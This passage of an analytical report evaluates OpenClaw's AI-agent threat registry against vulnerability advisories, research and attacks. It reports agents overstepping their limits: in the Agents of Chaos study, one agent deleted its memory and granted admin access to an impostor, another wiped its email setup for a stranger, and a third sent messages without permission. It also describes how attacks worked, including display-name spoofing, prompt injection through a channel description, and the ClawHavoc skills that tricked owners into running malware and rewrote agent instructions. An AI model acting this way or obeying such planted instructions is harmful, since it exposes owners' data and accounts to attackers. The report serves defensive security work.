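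False alarms matter too, because most skills are probably benign. In a marketplace with 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches 75 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would miss 25 malicious skills and flag 495 benign ones. Only about one in eight of its 570 flags would be correct, and volunteers would have to review them all or block hundreds of benign skills.

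For prompt injection, OpenClaw cites a contest in which attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. An owner's protection may depend heavily on the choice of model, which a single entry for the whole framework can't show. Both models are well behind the current ones.

OpenClaw's other figure, a success rate above 80 percent for attackers who adapt to the defenses, is more relevant to an open-source project because anyone can read the code that wraps outside content. The maintainers have added a random part to the wrapper's tags, so an attacker can't write a matching closing tag in advance. But hostile text can influence the model even when it is marked as untrusted, as OpenClaw acknowledges in its release notes.

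A success rate in a registry is useful only if the entry also gives the model, the software version, the date, the number of attempts and whether the attackers knew about the defense. If nobody has tested the defense this way, "not measured" is more informative than a rating such as "Medium-High".

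## Handling reports, setting scope and keeping the registry current

Anyone who finds a weakness in OpenClaw can propose a threat for the registry or privately report a vulnerability. The maintainers receive far more vulnerability reports than threat proposals, which probably leaves them little time for the registry.

### Proposing a threat

In its contribution guide, OpenClaw invites proposals from anyone, including people who know nothing about security or ATLAS. A contributor opens an issue (a public post in the project's tracker) and describes the attack in ordinary words. The affected components, a guess at the severity and links to research are optional. The maintainers promise a first review within 48 hours. They then check that the attack is feasible, choose the ATLAS technique, ID and risk level, and add the entry.

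These modest requirements suit people like the parent in the school email example, who might not know the term "prompt injection" but might notice an agent following instructions in a newsletter. But they leave all the specialist work to the maintainers, who have the least time for it.

OpenClaw's guide doesn't include the number of proposals received or accepted. The best-documented proposal is a set of eight threats from thebenignhacker, number 7 in the trust site's repository. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so at most six others came before it. By April no maintainer had visibly replied. In the only comment, someone recommended an outside service for governing agents. None of the eight IDs appears in the November documentation.

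The same person had more success with code. OpenClaw merged six related fixes, and the maintainers reused two of them in shared parts of the software. They evidently took the findings seriously, and they were right to fix the code first. But the proposal also described two unfixed problems, which users most needed to know about. One could let an attacker use a crafted image address to fetch data from a cloud provider's internal service. The other was the gateway's lack of rate limits, which the registry's entry on resource exhaustion partly covers.

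One proposal is too few to judge the process by, but the registry is better evidence. The documentation listed the same 22 threats in late November as in early February, despite almost ten months of open invitations. The trust site lists 15 more threats, but it isn't clear whether outsiders proposed any of them.

In July, OpenClaw told contributors to submit proposals to the trust site's repository, but by November it asked them to open a documentation issue instead. Someone has to carry over any proposals left in the repository.

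### 1,309 reports in 16 weeks

GitHub counts a private vulnerability report as a security advisory even before anyone has checked it. OpenClaw received 1,309 advisories by this count between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The table shows what happened to them.

| Reporter's or maintainers' severity label | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
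| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| Any other, or none | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |

The other 28 reports were in neither group. Steinberger writes that a security report used to mean stopping all other work, which was annoying when five arrived a year but became impossible at fifteen a day. Steinberger says the number of new reports has since fallen significantly and credits the project's security work, but gives no monthly figures.

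Steinberger also concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. The figures support this, but they may exaggerate the difference, because a real but overstated report leaves the critical group if maintainers lower its severity, while a rejected report may keep the reporter's original label.

"Invalid" can also mean several things. The reporter may have invented the flaw, repeated someone else's report, or accurately described something that the project allows. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things." Both are true, and they are closely related to two threats in the registry, malicious skills and token theft.

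The 746 rejected reports could therefore be useful to whoever maintains the registry, but outsiders can't check them. When the project behind the data transfer tool curl tried GitHub's reporting system, its founder found that a project couldn't publish invalid reports or label them for later statistics.

### AI-written reports

Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *The pressure* and earlier posts how AI changed the reports the project receives. Starting in April 2019, curl paid researchers more than $100,000 in rewards for finding 87 vulnerabilities. Over 15 percent of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Stenberg blamed careless AI-written reports, worse work by humans and a growing wish to find fault without helping. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

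The reports then improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports are no longer a problem, although almost every report now involves AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 percent. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months, so it is hard to know how much.

Even good reports added to the workload, because each real vulnerability needs a patch and an advisory. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every day on them.

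OpenClaw has no bounty, so it can't stop paying for reports as curl did. Steinberger thinks people report flaws in OpenClaw partly to advance their careers. The project published 41 percent of the reports it received, a much larger share than curl confirmed. The two projects may count reports differently, but the comparison suggests that OpenClaw's workload came as much from real flaws as from bad reports.

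Since 26 October, the curl project has wanted people to report low and medium vulnerabilities publicly and keep only the more serious ones private, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. In an agent project, this policy would also let volunteers link reports to the registry, but it would be riskier than in curl because a flaw that looks minor alone may let an attacker run commands when combined with another.

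*Patch the Planet*, a joint project of OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, uses AI to reduce maintainers' work. Engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check the findings themselves and write patches. They sent 64 pull requests to 19 projects in the first week, and the projects had merged 37 by the time of the announcement, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*.

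Checking and patching are still slow. By early November, Trail of Bits had found 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Projects had accepted patches for 472 of them, patches for another 207 were waiting for a decision, and 1,376 had no patch. Most of the findings may be minor. One engineer found 22 issues in a week of work on curl, and about a week later the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

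For registries, the most useful finding from Patch the Planet is that documentation improves AI-written reports. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance. Project-specific threat models and severity criteria reduced false positives the most, although Trail of Bits gives no before-and-after figures. One maintainer it quotes complained that other AI-written reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

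This gives maintainers another reason to keep a registry accurate. If someone gives an AI tool OpenClaw's threat model, which wrongly labels the Docker sandbox as the default, the tool may underrate an attack that runs commands on the owner's computer.

### The scope policy as a triage tool

Steinberger writes that the maintainers needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". Their tool is SECURITY.md, a file that sets out whom the software trusts and which reports they will accept.

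OpenClaw's *Security Policy* requires reporters to name the exact lines of code and the version they tested, and to show that the attack works on current code. They must also identify the documented trust boundary that the attack crosses and explain why none of the exclusions apply. Maintainers can then close many bad reports by citing the relevant exclusion, without reproducing the attack.

Three versions of the school email attack show how the policy works:

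- **The agent forwards private messages.** The maintainers would close this report because the hidden instruction didn't get past any control.
- **The agent runs a harmful command on a computer with the sandbox and approvals off.** They would close this one too, since OpenClaw documents running commands directly on the computer as its default.
- **The agent gets a harmful command past an approval check that the parent has turned on.** They would accept this report if the attack works on a current version.

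The parent could suffer equally in all three cases. The policy sorts reports by whether the project's code failed, which helps a programmer decide what to patch but doesn't show the parent how dangerous the attack is.

The exclusions can also hide a threat from users. For example, the maintainers reject reports in which an attacker writes malicious text into the agent's memory files, because anyone who can edit those files is already trusted. But a web page could contain instructions that make the agent write the text itself, and the maintainers would probably reject a report of that attack as prompt injection. Memory poisoning is also missing from the registry in the documentation, so a user could read both the exclusions and the registry without realizing that it is a threat.

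### The dispute over prompt injection

OpenClaw (2026) added the registry to its documentation on 8 February. The registry stated that "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model" and put direct prompt injection at the top of the risk matrix. But that month's version of SECURITY.md listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. A reader could reasonably conclude that the maintainers didn't want reports of the threat they considered most serious.

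The best defense of excluding prompt injection from scope is that a scope policy is only for flaws a programmer can fix, and no patch to OpenClaw will make a language model ignore every hostile instruction. If the maintainers treated each successful injection as a vulnerability, they might have to publish an advisory for every new wording.

This justifies rejecting the reports, but rejection also keeps successful attacks out of the advisories and may discourage people from reporting them. The threat at the top of the matrix could therefore have the weakest public record. The maintainers could solve this by keeping a separate log of successful injections, without promising to fix each one.

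OpenClaw later narrowed the exclusion in SECURITY.md to attacks that rely on prompt injection alone. It also replaced the registry's statement that nothing was out of scope with a reference to SECURITY.md as the "current source of truth for vulnerability-report scope".

The new wording resolves most of the contradiction, but it is still easy to misread because it appears under the registry's own "Scope" heading and lists prompt injection among the excluded reports. A hurried reader might think the threat model doesn't cover prompt injection, although it is still first in the matrix. It would be clearer to write "This registry includes threats that we do not accept as vulnerability reports" and mark those threats.

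### Agents of Chaos

The argument over *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question about what counts as a flaw in OpenClaw. The researchers gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with unrestricted command access and no limits on its tools, and some had administrator rights. The researchers then looked for ways to make the agents fail.

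One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the change in their existing chat because the account's ID had stayed the same. When the researcher opened a new private chat under the false name, the agent accepted them as its owner, deleted its own memory files and gave them administrator access.

Steinberger objects that the team presented an unsafe setup as what users get "out of the box", and writes that sharing an agent's tools with everyone who can message it "is the design, not a hidden auth bug".

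Steinberger has a point about the February version of the paper, which described the unrestricted access but didn't say that it differed from the defaults. Shapira and colleagues added this in a revised version and stated that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. They now describe the setup as "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system", although the abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings". The complaint that they used no sandbox is only partly right, because the virtual machines kept the agents away from personal computers but didn't restrict what an agent could do inside its own machine.

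The next table compares four of the cases with the scope policy and the registry. The second column is an inference from the policy's wording, not a decision by the maintainers.

| What happened | Likely result of a vulnerability report | Closest threat in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger claimed to be short of time and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine. | Rejected, because the stranger was allowed to message the agent | T-EXFIL-002, sending messages that contain private data |
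| An impostor used the owner's display name and had the agent delete its memory files. | Probably rejected, because the model accepted the name and no login check failed | T-ACCESS-002, spoofing of a permitted sender |
| After ten emails with large attachments, the owner's email server stopped working. | Probably rejected, because the failure was in the email server | T-IMPACT-002, resource exhaustion |
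| An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret. | Rejected, because the agent didn't get past any control | None |

So Steinberger is probably right that these cases aren't vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, but they still belong in a threat model. The first three would give existing entries some of the evidence they lack. The fourth shows a gap, because every threat in the registry involves an attacker and this stranger only wanted an email deleted.

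The two sides also agree about prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues call it "a structural feature, not a fixable bug", which supports the decision not to treat it as an ordinary vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about how far the results apply to ordinary users, and neither shows how many people share an agent with strangers. Steinberger writes that most of the recent security work addresses multi-user threats that most users never face but companies now do. If so, the assumption of a single trusted user no longer fits everyone who uses the software. The registry could list people misusing a shared agent's tools as a threat, even if the maintainers continued to reject reports about it.

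### The registry in February and November

A comparison of OpenClaw's February registry with the November version shows which parts the maintainers kept current.

| Part | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0-draft, dated 4 February | 1.0-draft, no date |
| Scope | Nothing out of scope | Refers to SECURITY.md for reports |
| Components | Six | Same six |
| Trust boundaries | Five | Same five, with new descriptions of some controls |
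| Data flows | Six | Same six, with the same protections |
| Threats | 22 IDs, on one page | Same 22 IDs, on eight pages |
| Risk matrix | 13 threats | Same 13, with the same likelihood, impact, level and priority |
| Attack chains | Three | Same three |
| Marketplace controls | Seven | Nine |
| Recommendations | Ten | Nine, with one marked as implemented in the core software |
| ATLAS mapping | Nine technique IDs | Same nine, for the same threats |
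| Important source files | Six | Same six, with the same risk levels |

The maintainers mostly updated descriptions of their own software, which a programmer can check against the code. They didn't change the parts that require reconsidering attackers, even though in those months OpenClaw published hundreds of advisories, MITRE expanded ATLAS and *Agents of Chaos* appeared.

A list of threats can go unchanged and still be current, because a broad threat such as a malicious skill should remain relevant for years. Unchanged ratings are harder to justify, because both the defenses and the attacks have changed.

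Without a review date on each entry, readers can't tell whether the maintainers reconsidered the ratings and kept them or simply never looked.

### When to review an entry

Apache Magpie, the set of skills for open-source maintainers, has a good method for finding gaps in its threat model. Its maintainers must assign every report one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as a valid vulnerability or an attack that requires an excluded capability. If none fits, they mark the report "MODEL-GAP", which means they can't close it and must revise the threat model. They must also revise the threat model if they closed a report because of an assumption that nobody had confirmed. Magpie has no published advisories, so its maintainers haven't had to use this method on nearly as many reports as OpenClaw receives.

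OpenClaw could get much of the benefit by requiring maintainers to fill in one extra field on each advisory with a threat ID or "none". At two minutes each, filling in this field for the 535 advisories would have taken about 18 hours over 16 weeks.

Other events should also prompt a review:

| Event | What to review | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory fits no entry. | Whether to add a threat or broaden one | A website took control of the gateway through the owner's browser. |
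| A new advisory has the same cause as an earlier one. | The threat's mitigations and rating | A second browser takeover followed a month later. |
| Maintainers reject a report as out of scope, although the attack worked. | The evidence for the matching threat | An impostor used the owner's display name. |
| A default or a control changes. | Every threat that relies on it | The threat model wrongly labels the Docker sandbox as the default. |
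| Someone completes a recommendation. | The threat's rating, and whether it needs another recommendation | The maintainers removed R-001, leaving one threat with no numbered recommendation. |
| MITRE releases a new version of ATLAS. | The technique IDs | The registry still uses T0009, which doesn't exist. |
| Three months pass without a review. | The highest-rated and unrated threats | The 13 ratings haven't changed since February. |

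If a small project can manage only two of these, the first and third are probably the best choices. Advisories can reveal a missing threat in the code, and rejected reports may be the only record of attacks that work through prompt injection alone.

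## Checking the registry against vulnerabilities and attacks

A threat registry amounts to a forecast of how people will attack the software, so anyone can compare it with what happened afterwards. For OpenClaw, advisories and audits show where the code had flaws, and reports of attacks show what criminals did. Most of the published flaws are outside the areas that OpenClaw ranks highest, but the largest known attack on its users was one of the registry's top threats.

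### Three measures

**Coverage** is the share of vulnerabilities or attacks in a set that match at least one registry entry. If a project has 50 advisories and 40 match an entry, coverage is 80 percent. The figure means little without the matching rule, because a broad entry such as "unauthorized access" would match almost anything.

**Agreement** measures how closely the registry's priorities match the number of vulnerabilities or attacks found in each area. The analyst takes every pair of areas with different priorities and calculates the percentage in which the higher-priority area also has more vulnerabilities or attacks. A score of 100 percent means the two orders match, and random priorities would score about 50 percent. A good registry can score below 100 percent, since a rare threat may deserve a high priority if it would do enough damage.

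**Delay** is the time from the first public report of an attack to the publication of a matching registry entry. It is negative if the registry listed the threat before that report. If there is still no entry, the delay is at least the time from the report to the most recent check.

### 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw that an attacker would target. The table also lists the closest match among the 22 threats in OpenClaw's documentation and its priority, from P0 (immediate) to P2 (medium-term). Where several threats fit equally well, it shows the one with the highest priority.

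| Part of the software | Advisories | Share | Closest threat | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | T-ACCESS-001, interception of a pairing code | P2 |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% | T-ACCESS-002, spoofing of a permitted sender | P2 |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | T-EXEC-004, bypass of command approval | P1 |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% | T-EXFIL-001, data theft through web requests | P1 |
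| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% | None | None |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% | T-PERSIST-001, malicious skill | P0 |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | T-EXEC-001, direct prompt injection | P0 |
| Operating system | 3 | 0.6% | T-IMPACT-001, unauthorized command execution | P1 |
| Model provider and other agents | 3 | 0.6% | None | None |

If an advisory counts as covered when its part of the software has any matching threat, 428 of the 470 advisories (91 percent) are covered. Of the 42 that are not, 39 concern the sandbox, including 2 critical and 14 high-severity advisories. OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox only as a defense and lists no threat in which an attacker breaks out of it.

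Coverage is much lower under a stricter matching rule. The registry's closest gateway threat is interception of a pairing code, but the gateway advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues describe involve stolen tokens, bypassed permission checks and malicious scripts in web pages. If those advisories count as uncovered, coverage falls to 65 percent. It falls to 49 percent if the spoofing threat also covers only the channel flaws that let a sender pose as someone else by changing a name. A project could therefore report 91 percent or 49 percent coverage from the same evidence, depending on how strictly it matched entries to flaws.

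The priorities agree poorly with the advisory counts. When two parts of the software have different priorities, the higher-priority part has more advisories in only 2 of 16 pairs. The result rises only to 3 of 14 if the gateway is rated P1, which could be justified because OpenClaw gives token theft that priority. Skills and model context, which contain the P0 threats, have 39 advisories between them, or 8.3 percent.

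### The low rating for sender spoofing

OpenClaw gives T-ACCESS-002, spoofing of a permitted sender, a low likelihood, although a quarter of the advisories concern chat channels.

Not all of these are about spoofing. Suwansathit and colleagues examined the 35 channel advisories in an earlier snapshot of 190. In 13, the software identified permitted senders by details that senders could change. Another 10 concerned webhooks (automatic messages from a chat service) that the software accepted without verifying their origin, and 12 involved leaked credentials or injected content. The GitLab advisory database describes a Slack flaw that, under one setting, let any Slack user who could message the bot run its privileged commands without spoofing anyone.

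If 13 in 35 is typical of all 119 channel advisories, about 44 concern changeable names. This rough estimate exceeds the total for skills and model context.

Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either. If the parent in the school email example had permitted the ID "alice", a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. On Telegram, owners who had listed usernames instead of numeric IDs were at risk, because when a permitted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next inherited the access. OpenClaw had an automated test confirming that permitted usernames worked. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test so that it passes only if the software blocks those usernames.

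Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake in 12 of the 15 channel adapters. That is hard to reconcile with the low likelihood rating the maintainers chose in February. The best defense of the rating is that an attacker also had to find the agent and know which names it accepted, which would be difficult with a private bot that only one family uses.

The low rating may be closer to the truth now. According to OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, the software grades each sender's identity as verified, asserted, unverified or mutable (changeable), and by default requires at least "asserted". Channels that use the grading therefore no longer accept changeable names by default. But the maintainers still list the residual risk as medium because some channels remain open to spoofing. The rating did not change after the fix, so unless the fix made little difference, the rating was wrong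 either before or after it.

### Why advisories are a biased sample

Advisories record the flaws that researchers looked for, found and reported. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 150 of the 470 advisories between 17 and 28 February, about 12 a day. The rate from March to mid-April was about 5 a day. The February peak probably reflects researchers' sudden interest in a famous project, because the number of flaws in the software is very unlikely to have halved by March.

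A single source that finds many vulnerabilities can also shape the sample. The security company AISLE reported that its AI analyzer had found 15 of the first 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, more than any other source. If such a tool is better at finding missing permission checks than sandbox flaws, the advisories will make missing permission checks look like the bigger problem.

Code structure also affects the number of advisories. Each of OpenClaw's channel adapters has its own code for checking senders, so the same mistake produced 13 advisories. If the adapters had shared one function, the mistake might have produced a single advisory while exposing just as many users.

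The results also depend on the date. In the snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy had the most, with 24 percent of the total, but by April it was third. In the earlier snapshot, 5 of 16 pairs agreed, with one tie, compared with 2 of 16 in April. The maintainers didn't change any priorities between the two snapshots.

The most serious bias affects the two P0 areas. Because of OpenClaw's scope policy, most successful prompt injections never become advisories. The few advisories about model context mostly concern faulty code. In one, the software copied a Slack channel's description into the agent's instructions, so anyone who could edit the description could instruct the agent. Malicious skills aren't flaws in OpenClaw's code either, so any number of them could appear on the marketplace without leading to an advisory.

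The 8.3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that OpenClaw ranks these threats too high. The large number of advisories for the gateway and channels is stronger evidence that it ranks threats there too low, because most of these advisories describe an entry point that the maintainers had to close.

### Conflicting advisory counts

Published totals for OpenClaw range from about a hundred advisories to more than six hundred. Most fit a single growing list:

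| Date in 2026 | Advisories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | 190 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 18 March | More than 280 | CertiK |
| 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | Zhang and colleagues |

The last three totals work out to a steady four or five new advisories a day. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026) gives the March figure and also counts more than 100 CVEs. Many advisories evidently had no CVE number, so a search for CVEs alone would have missed more than half of the published flaws.

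In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) cite public trackers with just over 100 advisories and 10 CVEs by April. They attribute the larger totals reported elsewhere to different rules for combining records. GitHub's own list of the project's advisories is better for checking a registry because it includes flaws that never received a CVE number.

### Other evidence about flaws

Other kinds of evidence show broadly the same pattern as the advisories, and access control leads in most of them. This suggests that bias in the advisories doesn't explain the whole pattern.

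Zhang and colleagues started from the 602 advisories and kept the 446 whose vulnerable code they could recover. The most common weakness was incorrect authorization, with 77 advisories. Adding four related classes, such as missing logins, brings the total for access control to 136, or 30 percent of the 446. Another 46 advisories cover flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, through a crafted path or a link that points elsewhere. None of the 22 threats in the documentation covers this kind of file access.

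The study uses many of the same advisories as Suwansathit and colleagues, so it only partly confirms the pattern. Scanning the whole program evenly would avoid some of the bias, but Zhang and colleagues found that this isn't yet practical. When they ran their scanner rules on the June version of OpenClaw and checked a sample of 50 findings by hand, only 6 were real.

Akhond and colleagues instead started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete security concerns, and gave them 521 weakness labels.

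| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Stored secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Access is again the largest category, but injection makes up a much larger share of the Reddit posts than model context does of the advisories. This is partly because injection here includes ordinary failures to check input. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scope policy, since people can post about an attack on Reddit without showing that it crossed a documented boundary.

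These labels don't measure attacks, and people on Reddit often repeat the news. One post in the sample, which warns of more than 900 exposed gateways, summarizes other people's findings. Other posts do describe harm. One user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another user's agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Neither user mentions an attacker, so even a registry that covered every attack could miss what happened to them.

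The best evidence on the current software is Trail of Bits' review, done as part of Patch the Planet. OpenClaw announced the results in *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that post, the reviewers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: 2 high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The count of 27 that appears beside this figure is of private advisories in the project's repository, which don't correspond one to one with confirmed flaws.

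Only 8 percent of these flaws were rated high or critical, compared with 33 percent of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The software may have improved, but professional reviewers may also rate flaws more cautiously than people who want credit for finding them.

ClawBeat lists several recurring causes. Permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps. The software sometimes had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule for one name didn't apply to the others. It also checked one resource and then acted on another, and let a long-running task continue after the owner had withdrawn its access. In versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the maintainers fixed everything that needed action.

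The registry covers few of these causes. Its access threats involve outsiders getting in, but most of these flaws let someone already connected exceed their permissions. In late November, two months after the announcement, OpenClaw's documentation still listed no threat of that kind. A single entry, such as "a user, device or task acts beyond its current permissions", would match several of the review's findings and many of the gateway advisories.

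### Malicious skills on ClawHub

None of the studies above shows how often criminals exploited a flaw. ClawHavoc, the best-documented criminal attack on OpenClaw users, didn't need a flaw in the code.

The security company Koi (2026) found the campaign by checking every skill on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the campaign worked. The attackers published skills with names close to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings to make them rank higher. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The skills infected Macs and Windows computers with malware that stole saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, server login keys and the keys that agents use to pay for language models.

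Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed one malicious skill, which was advertised as a source of Yahoo Finance data. Its instructions required the user to first install a tool called "openclawcli". On Windows, the tool was a download with encrypted contents, and on a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched a script from the attacker's server. The skill itself contained no malicious program for a scanner to find, and it never provided any financial data.

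OpenClaw's registry describes the overall attack well. One of its three attack chains goes from publishing a malicious skill to evading moderation to harvesting credentials. But the registry's main recommendation against malicious skills, running them in a sandbox, wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the agent passes on the instructions and the owner runs the command in their own terminal, outside OpenClaw's control. The case may also be a real example of ASI09, OWASP's entry on agents that persuade people to do something unsafe. There was otherwise little evidence for that entry.

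The campaign continued after its exposure. In May, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found that the server behind it was still in use. That server has the same address as the one in the fake Yahoo Finance skill. On 17 May, one account published two more skills carrying the campaign's malware, at least one of which posed as an assistant for the charting service TradingView. By then, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner were screening the marketplace.

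*MalSkills* (2026) presents a detection tool and reports a scan of 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces, in which manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed skills on three marketplaces that advertise security checks, including ClawHub. This is another reason to raise OpenClaw's rating for evasion of skill checks (T-EVADE-001).

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 later malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that most came from a few large campaigns using familiar methods. A few skills used methods specific to agents. One made every later session of the agent download and run the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again. Others rewrote the agent's instructions, giving it a new identity and new goals. Rewriting instructions this way resembles memory poisoning, which OpenClaw's documentation doesn't cover. Palo Alto Networks had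 already warned in January that skills could write directly to the agent's lasting memory.

### How many malicious skills?

Reports of the campaign give totals from 341 to 1,184, mainly because they count different things. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. Two weeks later it had found 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share fell from 12 percent to under 8. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, counts at least 1,184 skills that had ever been on the marketplace, including those already removed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces these to twelve accounts, one of which published 677.

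Smaller totals are also correct for what they count. VirusTotal (2026) counted 314 malicious skills from a single publisher. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76, because its researchers counted only skills they had checked by hand and didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted a copy under a new name as a new skill. If copies were combined, even the largest campaign might shrink to a few dozen skills.

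| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Skills confirmed by hand |
| 314 | VirusTotal | One publisher's skills in early February |
| 341 | Koi | Malicious skills among 2,857 on the marketplace |
| 824 | Koi | Total found by 16 February, as the marketplace passed 10,700 |
| At least 1,184 | Antiy | All malicious skills ever listed, including removed ones |

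A fifth of the marketplace could have been malicious in early February, but Koi's figures rule out a share that high by mid-February. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious skills, roughly 20 percent of the marketplace, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same share for just over 800. Those figures imply marketplaces of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills. A marketplace that small is possible for early February, when Antiy counted 3,498 skills left after the removals. Unit 42 cites an estimate of 17 percent by the security company Bitdefender for the first few weeks.

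None of these totals shows how many people the attackers harmed. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but the installation figure is suspect because the attackers inflated their download counts. A registry could reasonably cite the campaign as proof that criminals use malicious skills, without estimating the losses.

### Stolen credentials and exploited flaws

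The ClawHavoc malware is also evidence for T-ACCESS-003, theft of tokens from configuration and credential files. OpenClaw described this danger accurately, listing malware first among the routes for the attack and noting that the tokens are in plain text. Its only current mitigation, file permissions, doesn't stop malware that the owner has been tricked into running.

OpenClaw rates the likelihood of token theft as medium. That may be fair for someone who installs no outside skills, but it looks low for anyone choosing skills from ClawHub in early February. In its investigation that month, MITRE also warned that attackers could use stored credentials to take over the agent. Outside developers have since built tests for these attacks. SecurityWeek describes SecureClaw, a free tool that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation and looks for known signs of ClawHavoc and credential harvesting.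 OpenClaw's registry could link to checks like these.

Attackers have also exploited ordinary software flaws in other agent frameworks. Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Before version 1.3.0, it ran code that anyone sent to one of its web addresses, without requiring a login. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. Like OpenClaw's browser takeover flaw (CVE-2026-25253), it gave attackers control through the server around the model, without prompt injection. This supports giving more weight to OpenClaw's gateway flaws.

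CISA's list is a useful check because it requires evidence of exploitation, which an advisory doesn't. But it includes only flaws with a CVE number and a clear remedy, so it leaves out malicious skills, ordinary prompt injection, and the many OpenClaw flaws that have an advisory but no CVE.

### Which came first?

OpenClaw dated its first registry 4 February and published it on 8 February. Koi had disclosed ClawHavoc on 1 February, so the registry addressed malicious skills three days after that disclosure if counted from the date on the document, or seven days after if counted from publication. The general danger was public even earlier, because researchers had planted a test skill on ClawHub on 26 January.

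The next table compares the registry with the catalogs. It includes the browser takeover, a research finding with no known victims, because that case shows what happens when a threat never gets an entry.

| Attack or flaw | First public report | Catalogs | OpenClaw's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 1 February 2026 | Earlier: OWASP's supply chain entry, December 2025; ATLAS's poisoned agent tool, 30 January | Seven days later |
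| Theft of an agent's stored credentials, in the same campaign | 1 February 2026 | Earlier: ATLAS, September 2025 | Seven days later |
| Skills that rewrite an agent's instructions | June 2026 | Earlier: ATLAS's memory poisoning entry, September 2025 | No entry by late November |
| A website takes over the local gateway | Around 30 January 2026 | ATLAS, 30 January, because of this flaw | No entry after about ten months |
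| Code execution in Langflow | By May 2025 | Earlier, in general terms: OWASP's taxonomy, February 2025 | Not applicable |

The catalogs listed the threat first in four of the five cases, but mostly under broad categories. OpenClaw's maintainers could have learned from OWASP's supply chain entry that skills were a risk, but not that attackers would use a fake installation step, which they needed to know to stop the campaign. For Langflow, the category "unexpected code execution" was less useful than the old advice to require a login.

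The registry's short delays are weak evidence that OpenClaw adds threats quickly. It published all 22 threats at once, during the week when the campaign was in the news, and its documentation has gained none since. For any vulnerability or attack that became public after 8 February, the delay is therefore either negative, because a broad entry already covered it, or still growing. Maintainers could measure the delay better by recording the date of each new advisory or attack that fits no existing entry, and the date when the project adds an entry for it. The project has not added one for the browser takeover.

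## Judging how much assurance a registry gives

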